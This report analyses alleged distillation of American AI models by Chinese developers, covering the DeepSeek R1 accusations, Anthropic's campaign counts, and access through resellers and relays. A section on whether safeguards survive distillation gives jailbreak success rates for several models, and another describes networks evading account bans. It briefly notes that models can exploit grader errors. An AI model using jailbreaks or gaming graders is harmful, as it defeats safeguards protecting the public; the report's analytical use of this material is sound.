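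How far a skill extends beyond the training examples also varies. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested an 8-billion-weight student on 44 tasks of a kind it had not trained on. The teacher completed 20 of them, and the student completed 9 in one run and 11 in another. On a single narrow task, a student of that size can come much closer to its teacher. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) trained one to predict which parts of a document readers attend to, using the combined scores of five frontier models on 10,000 documents as the teacher. The student kept 90% of the teacher's advantage over a simple baseline and was statistically level with the best single frontier model.

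The one published measurement for a dangerous capability is in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026), a paper written partly by Anthropic staff. In hazardous chemistry, distillation closed about 40% of the gap between an open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

Apart from this last study, the experiments mostly test mathematics and other easily scored tasks, and their students have at most 32 billion weights. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, has 671 billion, according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A larger student can learn more from its teacher, but it also starts closer to the teacher's ability, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for the leading Chinese models.

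### How much do the accused developers owe to distillation?

Anthropic has made the strongest claims about capability of any company that says it was copied. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), it says its own research found "significant uplift" from distillation in programming, reasoning and the use of software tools, with fewer exchanges than the accused developers had collected. It also says a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous capabilities, including biological and cyber ones, even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning ability improves performance on nearly every task.

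The first claim fits the published experiments, since s1 improved greatly with 1,000 examples. The claim about dangerous subjects is harder to assess. In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues found no improvement on tasks that the ChatGPT data barely covered, but they tested conversation data without reasoning traces. Methods of reasoning may carry over to new subjects while specialised facts do not. In that case the gain on each dangerous task would depend on how much relevant information the student model had already learned.

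Anthropic has not published enough detail for others to check either claim. Its report does not name the student model, state how many exchanges it was trained on, give its scores before and after training, or describe a control. The report says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not estimate how much weaker those models would have been without it. Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses, so independent confirmation matters.

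In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI call distillation the "core" of the accused companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". The agencies say it significantly shortens development and lowers its cost, but they give no figure for either. They infer distillation's importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

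The scale of the traffic is good evidence that the developers value the answers, but weaker evidence of how much their models improved, because a large amount of data can add little. Some of the traffic also had other purposes. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal training systems, and that Moonshot passed Claude's answers to its own customers as if they came from Moonshot's model. Moonshot saved at least some of those answers for training, but nobody outside the company knows what share. The agencies may have unreleased intelligence that supports a stronger conclusion.

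Nathan Lambert thinks distillation matters less. In Interconnects, he calls its benefits "very jagged". A developer without its own training pipeline for some skill can get a massive boost from a leading model's answers, and he considers Claude's ability to work through long tasks with software tools especially worth copying. For other skills the gain may be small, and data from some teacher models can make the student model worse. He would not call distillation a crucial factor in what the Chinese developers achieve after pretraining, and he doubts anyone could easily measure its effect in months saved.

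Lambert wrote in February 2026, when Anthropic had reported 16 million exchanges in total. Anthropic's September figure for Alibaba alone is more than nine times as large. This weakens any argument that the campaigns were too small to matter, though Lambert made that argument mainly about DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges. His other arguments still hold, because developers must still work out which answers help and run reinforcement learning on their own chips.

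The two sides disagree more about what the developers would have achieved without a rival's answers than about what they did. A company that used those answers in every training run could have reached nearly the same result slightly later with answers from an open-weight model. A company could also use them in only one stage of training but depend on them completely for that stage.

### Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and the benchmark gap

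Benchmark scores alone don't show how much capability a model gains from distillation. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one number. SCSP reports a score of 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, which may partly explain why the two scores are close.

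The link between these two models is uncertain. The agencies do not say how much data Moonshot took. Anthropic says only one distillation case in its September report involved a Fable or Mythos model. The attempt on Fable it describes came from Zhipu, another Chinese developer. In the ten-day sample of Moonshot's traffic that Anthropic reports, the vast majority of requests went to Opus, an older and less capable line.

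Even if Moonshot did train on Fable 5, the scores would not show how much it gained. SCSP, which regards distillation as a serious threat, states that "convergence does not establish causation". Kimi K3's score of 158 reflects its pretraining data, its design, Moonshot's chips and the skill of its engineers, as well as any answers from Claude. If the model would have scored 157 without distillation, distillation added one point, but if it would have scored 140, distillation added 18.

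The gap also depends on how fast the leading models improve, so a narrowing gap doesn't prove that distillation works. By SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch's chart, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies say that Chinese companies were distilling American models throughout 2025. The release of better American models is a simpler explanation for the wider gap than distillation no longer working.

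The scores may also overstate the capability of some developers' models more than others'. Lambert says in Interconnects that Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks differently, which makes their models look somewhat closer to American ones than they are.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A useful test would train several copies of the same pretrained model and change only the source of the data. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) provides part of the design, although its aim was to detect distillation. It combined different students, teachers and sets of prompts, but kept the number of passes over the data, learning rate and batch size the same in every run so that these settings could not explain differences between the students.

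An experiment to measure the value of a closed teacher would compare three groups of student models. The first would train on the teacher's answers. The second would train on answers to the same prompts, filtered the same way, from the best available open-weight model or an earlier version of the student. The third would get no new answers, and the money saved would go toward more reinforcement learning. All three groups would then go through the same further reinforcement learning, because a head start might disappear once the students learn from their own attempts.

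The researchers would test every student on new problems, including some in subjects the prompts did not cover, and repeat the runs with different numbers of exchanges. They should also keep training the groups without a closed teacher until their scores matched those of the groups that had one. The extra computing and time this took would show how much delay the teacher had removed, which is more relevant to a restraint pledge than a difference in scores.

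The accused developers could run the most realistic version of the experiment by leaving the suspect data out of one training run, but they have little reason to publish the result. Anthropic could come close by training an open-weight model on the exchanges it recorded from a single campaign. No version would isolate the effect completely, because even a student model that never trains on purchased answers has probably learned from some answers in its pretraining data. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the pretraining data for DeepSeek-V3 included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models.

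### Can a student overtake its teacher?

Gudibande and colleagues considered imitation models "roughly upper-bounded" by their teacher, which is a reasonable expectation when a student simply reproduces whatever the teacher writes. But suppose the teacher solves 60% of a set of problems, and the developer can check the results and delete the wrong solutions. The student then trains only on correct solutions, which are better than the teacher's average answer. Further reinforcement learning may let the student solve problems that the teacher could not.

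The 4-billion-parameter student in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* outperformed its teacher, but those in *Solving Without Stopping* stayed below theirs, and the smallest fell furthest short. Some apparent wins are measurement errors. A student in *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* scored higher than its teacher at judging how urgent a text was, but the researchers attribute this to an unbalanced set of reference answers.

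A student model can also have several teachers. The student in *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* matched the best of the five frontier models but fell slightly short of all five combined. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the accused companies try to take the best capabilities of each American model, and list versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the sources. A developer that succeeded could have a model that matches each source in its strongest subject and is therefore better overall than any of them.

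Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was for a time better than its larger Opus model, and Lambert, writing in Interconnects, attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus inside the company. He thinks Chinese models are unlikely to overtake American ones through distillation, but he rejects the argument that distillation makes overtaking them impossible. However, Anthropic could draw on unreleased versions of Opus, while an outside developer can train only on what the seller offers.

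### Do safeguards carry over?

In February 2026, Anthropic said that safeguards were unlikely to survive distillation. In September it went further, saying that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer", but it did not report how it had tested this.

In their 2023 experiments, Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models produced toxic text less often as they trained on more ChatGPT conversations. The models had learned to decline questionable requests as ChatGPT did. Their training data came from ordinary users, who had asked ChatGPT about all sorts of things and had sometimes been refused.

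Whether refusals carry over therefore probably depends on which responses the developer asks for and keeps. Also, the 2023 result concerns toxic language, and a student model could learn to avoid insults but still help with a dangerous technical task, particularly if a user tries to get round its refusals.

DeepSeek's own tests of R1 show how far a model's safety can lag behind its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* compares several models on harmful questions, asked first directly and then with jailbreaks (instructions designed to defeat a model's refusals). The table gives the share of unsafe answers.

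| Model | Asked directly | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek's external filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |

These figures show how much of the protection can come from a filter that people who download R1 do not get. DeepSeek advises people who build services on its open models to add similar controls, but someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to do so. The figures do not show that distillation removed any safeguards, because how much R1 learned from American models is disputed and DeepSeek's other training could have produced the same weakness.

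Researchers could test fairly easily whether refusals carry over by measuring how often a student refuses dangerous requests before and after distillation, using one set of exchanges that includes the teacher's refusals and another that leaves them out. If refusals did carry over, a seller could somewhat reduce the danger of copied models by making its own model refuse clearly and often, at least until someone fine-tuned the refusals away.

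## What was DeepSeek accused of in 2025, and what does the evidence show?

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. The model scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek had also said that training V3, the model R1 was built on, cost only $5.6 million. By the end of the month, American companies and officials were suggesting that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI.

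That accusation can mean three things, and each needs different evidence. It can mean that DeepSeek's staff collected answers from OpenAI's models, which OpenAI could show from its account records. It can mean that DeepSeek trained on those answers, which outsiders can hardly establish without DeepSeek's internal records. Or it can mean that R1's ability depended on the answers, so that DeepSeek could not have built a comparable model at about the same time without them. People who repeat the accusation often treat evidence of collection as proof of training and dependence too.

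### The first accusations

OpenAI said in late January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation, but did not publish it. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they thought might have links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in late 2024. If so, they took it shortly before R1's release, when it could still have influenced the model. The public account did not include which OpenAI models these people had used or what they did with the answers. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times.

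David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was more definite, telling Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models. He did not describe the evidence. He also said DeepSeek was "squeezing more juice" out of older chips, which is a separate explanation for a strong, cheap model.

OpenAI's o1 was the suspected source because few other models could reason at length before R1 appeared. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full version in December, but hid its reasoning traces from users. Nolan (2025) pointed out in Fortune that o1's visible answers also went step by step and might be enough to train a rival. She added that OpenAI might struggle to prove what DeepSeek had done without access to DeepSeek's internal data.

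Later accounts made these early reports sound firmer than they were. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testified to Congress for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, that independent reporting had corroborated the claims about R1. He cited a Wall Street Journal story about OpenAI's investigation and Nolan's article, whose headline repeated what Sacks had said. Both articles reported the accusers' own claims, so neither was independent corroboration.

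### The House report of April 2025

On 16 April 2025, the bipartisan House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025). In the executive summary, the committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create its model. Its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), omitted that qualification and presented the unlawful use of American material in training as fact.

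Gizmodo reports that OpenAI, the company that had complained, influenced the committee's report. Congress had good reason to ask OpenAI, which held the account records, but a finding based on OpenAI's claims adds little to them.

According to the same report, DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that the United States restricts from export to China. If so, R1's quality is less surprising. Part of the case against DeepSeek in early 2025 was that it could not have built such a good model honestly on such a small budget. With far more chips than outsiders assumed, DeepSeek would have had less need to train on answers from another company's model.

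### DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1

DeepSeek replied most fully in September 2025, when Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper together with the correspondence between its researchers and the referees. The company's main defence is its training method. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a first model, R1-Zero, that the researchers trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone, with no example solutions from people or other models.

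They started from V3-Base, which is V3 before any fine-tuning. For each problem, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program checked whether the final answer was correct, or ran the code against tests, and gave each attempt a reward r. The researchers then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose that four of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less so. (The researchers gave equal weight to a second reward, for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places, which this example leaves out.)

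Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each, and the model made about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This process doesn't require a teacher model. DeepSeek also avoided using a neural network to grade the reasoning problems, because a model can learn to exploit the grader's errors.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek built R1 in further stages. It trained on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a more natural, conversational style, ran reinforcement learning again, and then fine-tuned on a larger set of examples before a last round of reinforcement learning. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, puts the larger set at 800,000 examples. About 600,000 involve reasoning, and according to the survey R1 itself generated the traces. The other 200,000 cover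 writing, role-play and similar tasks, and some of them appear to come from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3.

DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models quotes the company as saying that it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without adding synthetic data, but that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

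The first denial covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI, and the second covers only the base model's pretraining data. Neither covers the examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune V3, some of which seem to have been used to train R1 too. DeepSeek could therefore have trained R1 on non-reasoning answers from GPT-4o without contradicting either denial, though there is no public proof that it did. DeepSeek also says it licenses data from other companies, which could have used a closed model to produce some of it.

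The referees could examine the method but could not audit everything that went into the model, and DeepSeek has not published its training data. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study of how R1 reasons, notes that few details about the data are available and says that DeepSeek probably filtered it heavily, and corrected some of it, to get particular patterns of reasoning. It therefore warns against assuming that R1 developed its human-like habits by itself.

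### OpenAI's memo of February 2026

OpenAI sent the House committee a memo on 12 February 2026 with more specific allegations about how DeepSeek got access. According to a Reuters story in The News, OpenAI said it had "observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing methods to circumvent" its restrictions. It said these accounts reached the models through third-party routers (services that pass requests on) that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI also described networks of unauthorised resellers and accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on what it and other American laboratories had developed.

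The memo also says that DeepSeek's employees wrote code to obtain outputs from American models "for distillation in programmatic ways", as Just Security quotes it. APIs are meant to be used through code, so this proves little. The people involved also hid the source of their requests, which is stronger evidence, though people in China may do that simply to get access, because OpenAI does not offer its services there.

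OpenAI can see who sends requests to its servers unless the senders successfully disguise themselves, so its memo is useful evidence that DeepSeek's staff collected answers. But OpenAI is also a competitor that was asking the government for help, and in the published quotations it doesn't explain how it linked the accounts to DeepSeek's employees. Just Security considers that the memo corroborates Anthropic's account, from later the same month, of DeepSeek's use of Claude. The two companies reported similar behaviour on separate services, which makes a simple mistake by either less likely.

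The memo says much less about R1. Bloomberg's story describes it as a warning about DeepSeek's efforts to train R1's successor, and the quoted passages about routers and code give no dates. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, also describes the conduct as continuing over the year after R1's release. But the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, responded by comparing the conduct to "when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek", as though the earlier accusation had been proved. Evidence that DeepSeek collected answers in 2025 would make it more plausible that it had done so in 2024, but could not show what went into R1, which was already finished.

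### The agencies' advisory and its dates

The broadest claim comes from an advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, which MeriTalk dates to 8 September 2026. The agencies say that DeepSeek had been running an organised distillation campaign against American models since at least late 2024 to generate training data for its own models, including R1. Unlike OpenAI, the agencies do not sell a competing model, and they can draw on intelligence that companies lack. But in their section on DeepSeek, they do not say how many accounts or exchanges were involved or give any examples of the requests.

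It does list twelve teachers that DeepSeek supposedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Release dates provide a simple check, because DeepSeek could not have trained a model on answers from one that did not yet exist. But DeepSeek reuses names, which complicates the check. It released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, updated V3 in March and R1 in May, and continued the V3 line with V3.1 in August, an experimental V3.2 in September and the final V3.2 in December.

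| Teacher, as the agencies name it | Public release | Earliest DeepSeek models it could plausibly have helped train |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Original V3 and R1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Original V3 and R1 |
| GPT-4 Mini | July 2024 if this means GPT-4o mini, April 2025 if GPT-4.1 mini | Original V3 and R1, or only the updated R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Updated V3 or R1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | Spring 2025 | Updated R1 |
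| GPT-4 Nano | April 2025, if this means GPT-4.1 nano | Updated R1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025, six days before the updated R1 | V3.1 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025, about two weeks before V3.1 | Experimental V3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025, on the same day as the experimental V3.2 | Final V3.2 |

Of the twelve models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a "mini" model were available before the original R1 came out. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not exist in mid-2025, so the agencies' dates must be wrong for at least those three. OpenAI also never released models under the exact names "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano".

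The most likely explanation is that the agencies used "R1 and V3" to mean every model with those names and gave an end date for the campaign that was too early. The list would then make sense, because even Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out two months before the final V3.2. This explanation also fits FDD's account that, soon after the updated R1 appeared in 2025, some developers claimed DeepSeek had trained it on Gemini. The errors therefore do not disprove the campaign, but most of the list cannot support the accusation about the R1 that caused alarm in January 2025.

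The list also leaves out o1. R1 was originally suspected of having learned to reason from o1. The two teachers that certainly came early enough, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were not reasoning models. They can explain a solution step by step when asked, but R1's long traces differ from such explanations in their checks and changes of direction. The skills that the agencies say DeepSeek extracted also make o1 a less likely source. They include legal work, creative and professional writing, answering questions, coaching and tool use. Only one item, "Writing using CoT drafts", mentions reasoning traces, and the list includes neither mathematics nor competition programming.

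Answers of this kind would have fitted best among R1's 200,000 non-reasoning examples or in V3's fine-tuning data, and DeepSeek's denials don't cover either. If DeepSeek used GPT-4o there, it broke OpenAI's terms and got a more polished assistant for less work, but that would not show that R1's mathematical ability came from OpenAI's models.

### The $5.6 million figure

The agencies also call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the "true cost" of the data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which multiplies about 2.8 million hours of processor time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It covers the final training of V3 and, as DeepSeek said in the report, excludes earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek later estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost about $294,000 more.

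The $5.6 million quoted as the price of developing R1 is too low, whether or not DeepSeek distilled anything, because it excludes salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips. Adding the price of another company's answers would probably change the figure very little. At $25 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $250,000, or less than 5% of the quoted sum. The agencies attribute only "billions of tokens" to all six accused companies together.

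The agencies may instead mean the money that OpenAI and others spent on building the teacher models. If so, the figure could mislead a government that wanted to know how much it would cost a developer to build such a model without a teacher. The size of the error would depend on how much the teachers' answers contributed to V3 and R1, and the advisory includes no estimate of that.

### How strong is each claim?

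The best-supported accusation is that people linked to DeepSeek collected answers from American models. Microsoft's reported observation, OpenAI's memo and the agencies' advisory all describe this, and none of DeepSeek's published statements about R1's training data rules it out. The three accounts may overlap, since Microsoft was working with OpenAI and the agencies may have relied partly on what companies told them. Outsiders also cannot verify the link to DeepSeek. Even so, DeepSeek's staff probably did collect answers, and probably started before R1's release.

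DeepSeek probably also trained some of its models on these outputs, if only because a company would have little reason to hide large-scale collection it did not intend to use. The case is stronger for the later V3 models than for the original R1. A provenance test, which checks statistically whether one model was trained on another's outputs, might help settle the question for R1, since its weights are public.

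Mahmood also points out that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT, which he takes as a sign of how heavily DeepSeek had distilled. But the web pages that DeepSeek admits using would produce the same effect, because people had been posting ChatGPT's answers online for two years, often with its name attached. A model can pick up a name from a small part of its training data, so this is little evidence of how much DeepSeek distilled. It is also poor evidence of a deliberate campaign, since a developer who wanted to hide the source of its data could easily have searched for "ChatGPT" and deleted the matches.

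Mahmood also estimates that DeepSeek's researchers probably used a few accounts to create a few thousand samples for R1, and cites the R1 paper. The paper mentions thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, but it does not attribute them to an outside model or describe any accounts. The estimate also does not fit easily with his claim that V3's confusion about its name shows distillation on a substantial scale.

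A few thousand samples could still have mattered. Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled a model's AIME score with 1,000 samples, but their model had not been through this kind of reinforcement learning. By DeepSeek's account, R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME before the later stages, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%. Whatever DeepSeek added in between, from any source, raised the score by only about two points. It probably improved R1's writing and readability much more, which helped make the model popular.

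Dependence is therefore the weakest of the three claims, though DeepSeek's defence assumes that it trained R1-Zero as it says and that V3-Base did not owe its strength to OpenAI. Outsiders can't fully check either. Reinforcement learning of this kind works only if the model sometimes finds the right answer by itself. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed the Nature paper, explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that training can move a correct answer from somewhere among the model's 15 most likely guesses to first place. V3-Base was already more accurate than GPT-4o on the reasoning problems. Science News adds that AI-written text in V3-Base's web data may partly explain why it guessed so well.

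Nobody has measured how much that text contributed. If it was important, R1 depended partly on OpenAI's models, but through public web pages, so OpenAI could not have prevented this by closing DeepSeek's accounts.

Mahmood's remaining argument is that Chinese models consistently trail American ones by a few months, a pattern he thinks independent research would be very unlikely to produce. A fairly steady delay could also come from published research, engineers knowing which approach has just worked elsewhere, or a persistent shortage of chips. Mahmood concedes it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

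R1 matters for a restraint pledge mainly because it followed o1 so soon. DeepSeek published it about four months after OpenAI released the preview of o1 and less than two months after the full version. If DeepSeek's account is broadly right, reinforcement learning on its own base model produced most of R1's reasoning ability, and a complete ban on distillation would have delayed the release only slightly.

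## How did the campaigns reported in 2026 reach closed models, and how large were they?

Most public figures on the size of distillation campaigns come from three disclosures Anthropic made in 2026, the first in February. These figures cover only exchanges with its own model, Claude, so they leave out whatever the same developers took from GPT, Gemini or Grok. No outsider has verified them. When OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in early 2025, it did not say how many answers DeepSeek had taken.

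The February announcement named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba in a June letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, and that Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, signed it. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* quotes the letter's figures. The September report accuses seven Chinese developers and gives counts for five.

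| Developer | Period (2026 where dated) | Exchanges | Accounts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February, dates not given | Over 150,000 | Share of about 24,000 | Anthropic, February |
| Moonshot | Before 23 February, dates not given | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds, out of the same 24,000 | Anthropic, February |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February, dates not given | Over 13 million | Share of the same 24,000 | Anthropic, February |
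| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | Anthropic, September |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Anthropic's June letter, in Music Business Worldwide |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools | Anthropic, September |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | Anthropic, September |
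| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | Anthropic, September |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Anthropic, September |

SenseTime and MiniMax are the two developers without a count in September. The NSA, CISA and FBI also accuse StepFun of distilling Claude and GPT models between late 2025 and early 2026. Google has separately reported a campaign of about 100,000 prompts against Gemini, much smaller than most of the campaigns in the table.

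All the campaigns in the September report targeted generally available models. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use.

### Why the counts do not add up to a total

The two Alibaba rows overlap from 1 May to 5 June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, the total from 22 April to the end of July is between 151 million and 180 million.

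Even if the September figure includes every exchange in the June letter to the senators, that leaves at least 122 million for the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the period the letter covers. Alibaba's traffic therefore seems to have more than tripled after that period, unless Anthropic later traced earlier exchanges that it had missed. The September report puts the peak at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

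The February and June figures do not overlap. SCSP adds them to get 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts, but that total leaves out the much larger September counts. Adding accounts across developers is riskier than adding exchanges, because one account can carry requests from several developers.

Moonshot's September total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but it covers three months and DeepSeek's covers two weeks. DeepSeek sent about 860,000 requests a day, Moonshot 250,000, Zhipu 200,000 and Xiaomi 20,000. Anthropic does not explain why it chose the two weeks it reported for DeepSeek, so they may have been unusually busy. Still, they contain about 80 times as many exchanges as the whole DeepSeek campaign it reported in February, which Lambert called barely a substantive experiment.

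The number of exchanges also differs from the number of training examples, since a single programming task can produce dozens of exchanges. Developers also used Claude to process material they had. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in ten days of June, and says most of them cleaned up reasoning traces that Zhipu had already collected. Xiaomi had Claude tidy long conversations and judge the quality of answers. This work improves a training set, but the number of exchanges is a poor measure of the set's size.

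### Accounts opened through transfer stations

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Transfer stations open accounts in places where Claude is sold and resell the access, so Anthropic sees the station's account but does not directly see the customer behind it.

According to Anthropic, the operators open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic bans an account, the network replaces it.

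The largest reported campaign was Alibaba's. Anthropic says Alibaba's operators used two main pools of accounts and quickly moved their traffic to the second when Anthropic banned the first. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so competing developers apparently bought access from the same resellers.

Many other customers use these networks for purposes other than distillation. One reseller in the September report served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had Claude draft a grant application for poxvirus research. A Chinese studio used similar services to run fake personas on more than 20 dating apps. A reseller network's total traffic is therefore a poor measure of distillation, and Anthropic has to separate the distillers' requests from everyone else's before counting them.

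Resellers may also make the answers much cheaper. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost between $38 million and $94 million if priced in the same way as the 16 million reported in February. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese developers save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams. Subscriptions have a flat fee, so heavy users pay less for each answer. If a reseller uses a stolen key, the key's owner may get the bill.

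Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own transfer station through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax built it to collect exchanges for training. That may be right, but the choice of models is weak evidence. Chinese customers can already get Chinese models directly, so a reseller that only wanted to make money might also offer only American ones. Anthropic does not say in its report whether it has evidence that MiniMax kept the exchanges.

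### Cloud platforms and aggregators

Large cloud platforms also offer closed models to their own business customers. Aggregators let a customer use models from many developers through one account, and software companies often use these services to compare models or to switch when one is unavailable. In both cases, requests reach the model's developer through another company, so the developer may learn less about the person who wrote them than it would about a direct customer.

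The NSA, CISA and FBI list both among the routes Chinese developers use, and say aggregators automatically obscure information about the user. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the overall tactic as spreading requests across different accounts, models and platforms. Each seller then sees only part of a campaign, and that part may look like the traffic of an ordinary business.

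Moonshot's first campaign is the closest Anthropic comes to a named case. In February it said that Moonshot had used hundreds of accounts over several kinds of access, a variety that made the campaign harder to recognise as a single one. It did not list the kinds of access, though it said that reseller networks in general spread their traffic over its own API and outside cloud platforms. Its counts don't separate exchanges by kind of access, so outsiders can't tell how much difference closing one would make.

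### Passing on customers' requests

In its later campaign, Moonshot secretly used Claude to answer some requests from users of its Kimi model and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period, sent through accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

This gives a developer free training prompts on the subjects that paying users care about. Customers write the prompts, so they vary as much as ordinary traffic. The developer can also show customers better answers than its own model would have given.

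The last advantage suggests another motive. A company short of chips or worried about losing customers might forward requests to keep its service running well, and collect training data as a by-product. The relay was probably a small part of Moonshot's traffic. If it had continued at the same rate from May to July, it would have totalled about 2.8 million requests, 12% of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic reports for the period. There may have been other relays, since Anthropic describes this one as a single instance.

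Anthropic says DeepSeek also relayed requests. It identified people using its models through programming tools such as Claude Code and sent some of their requests to Claude Opus. Xiaomi instead answered its customers with its own model, saved the conversations, and later sent them to Claude to generate training data. Many of these conversations were with people who reached Xiaomi's model through aggregators popular in the United States and Europe. Xiaomi had offered one model free for a trial period, and most of its traffic to Claude began as the trial was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi ran the trial partly to gather these conversations, though free trials are also a common way to win users.

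Anthropic says the material Moonshot relayed to Claude included live passwords for a Russian government database and footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites. Chinese and Russian organisations that had chosen a Chinese model were apparently sending confidential material to an American company. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, says in *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, that an American company that routed requests this way would face "a large privacy scandal". Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told its customers.

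### Buying records of other people's conversations

A developer can also train on Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests. Transfer stations, aggregators and applications built on Claude can log the requests and answers that pass through them, and some sell the logs. Anthropic says SenseTime bought conversations of this kind from data vendors and included them in its training data. The people who wrote the requests often did not know that anyone was saving them.

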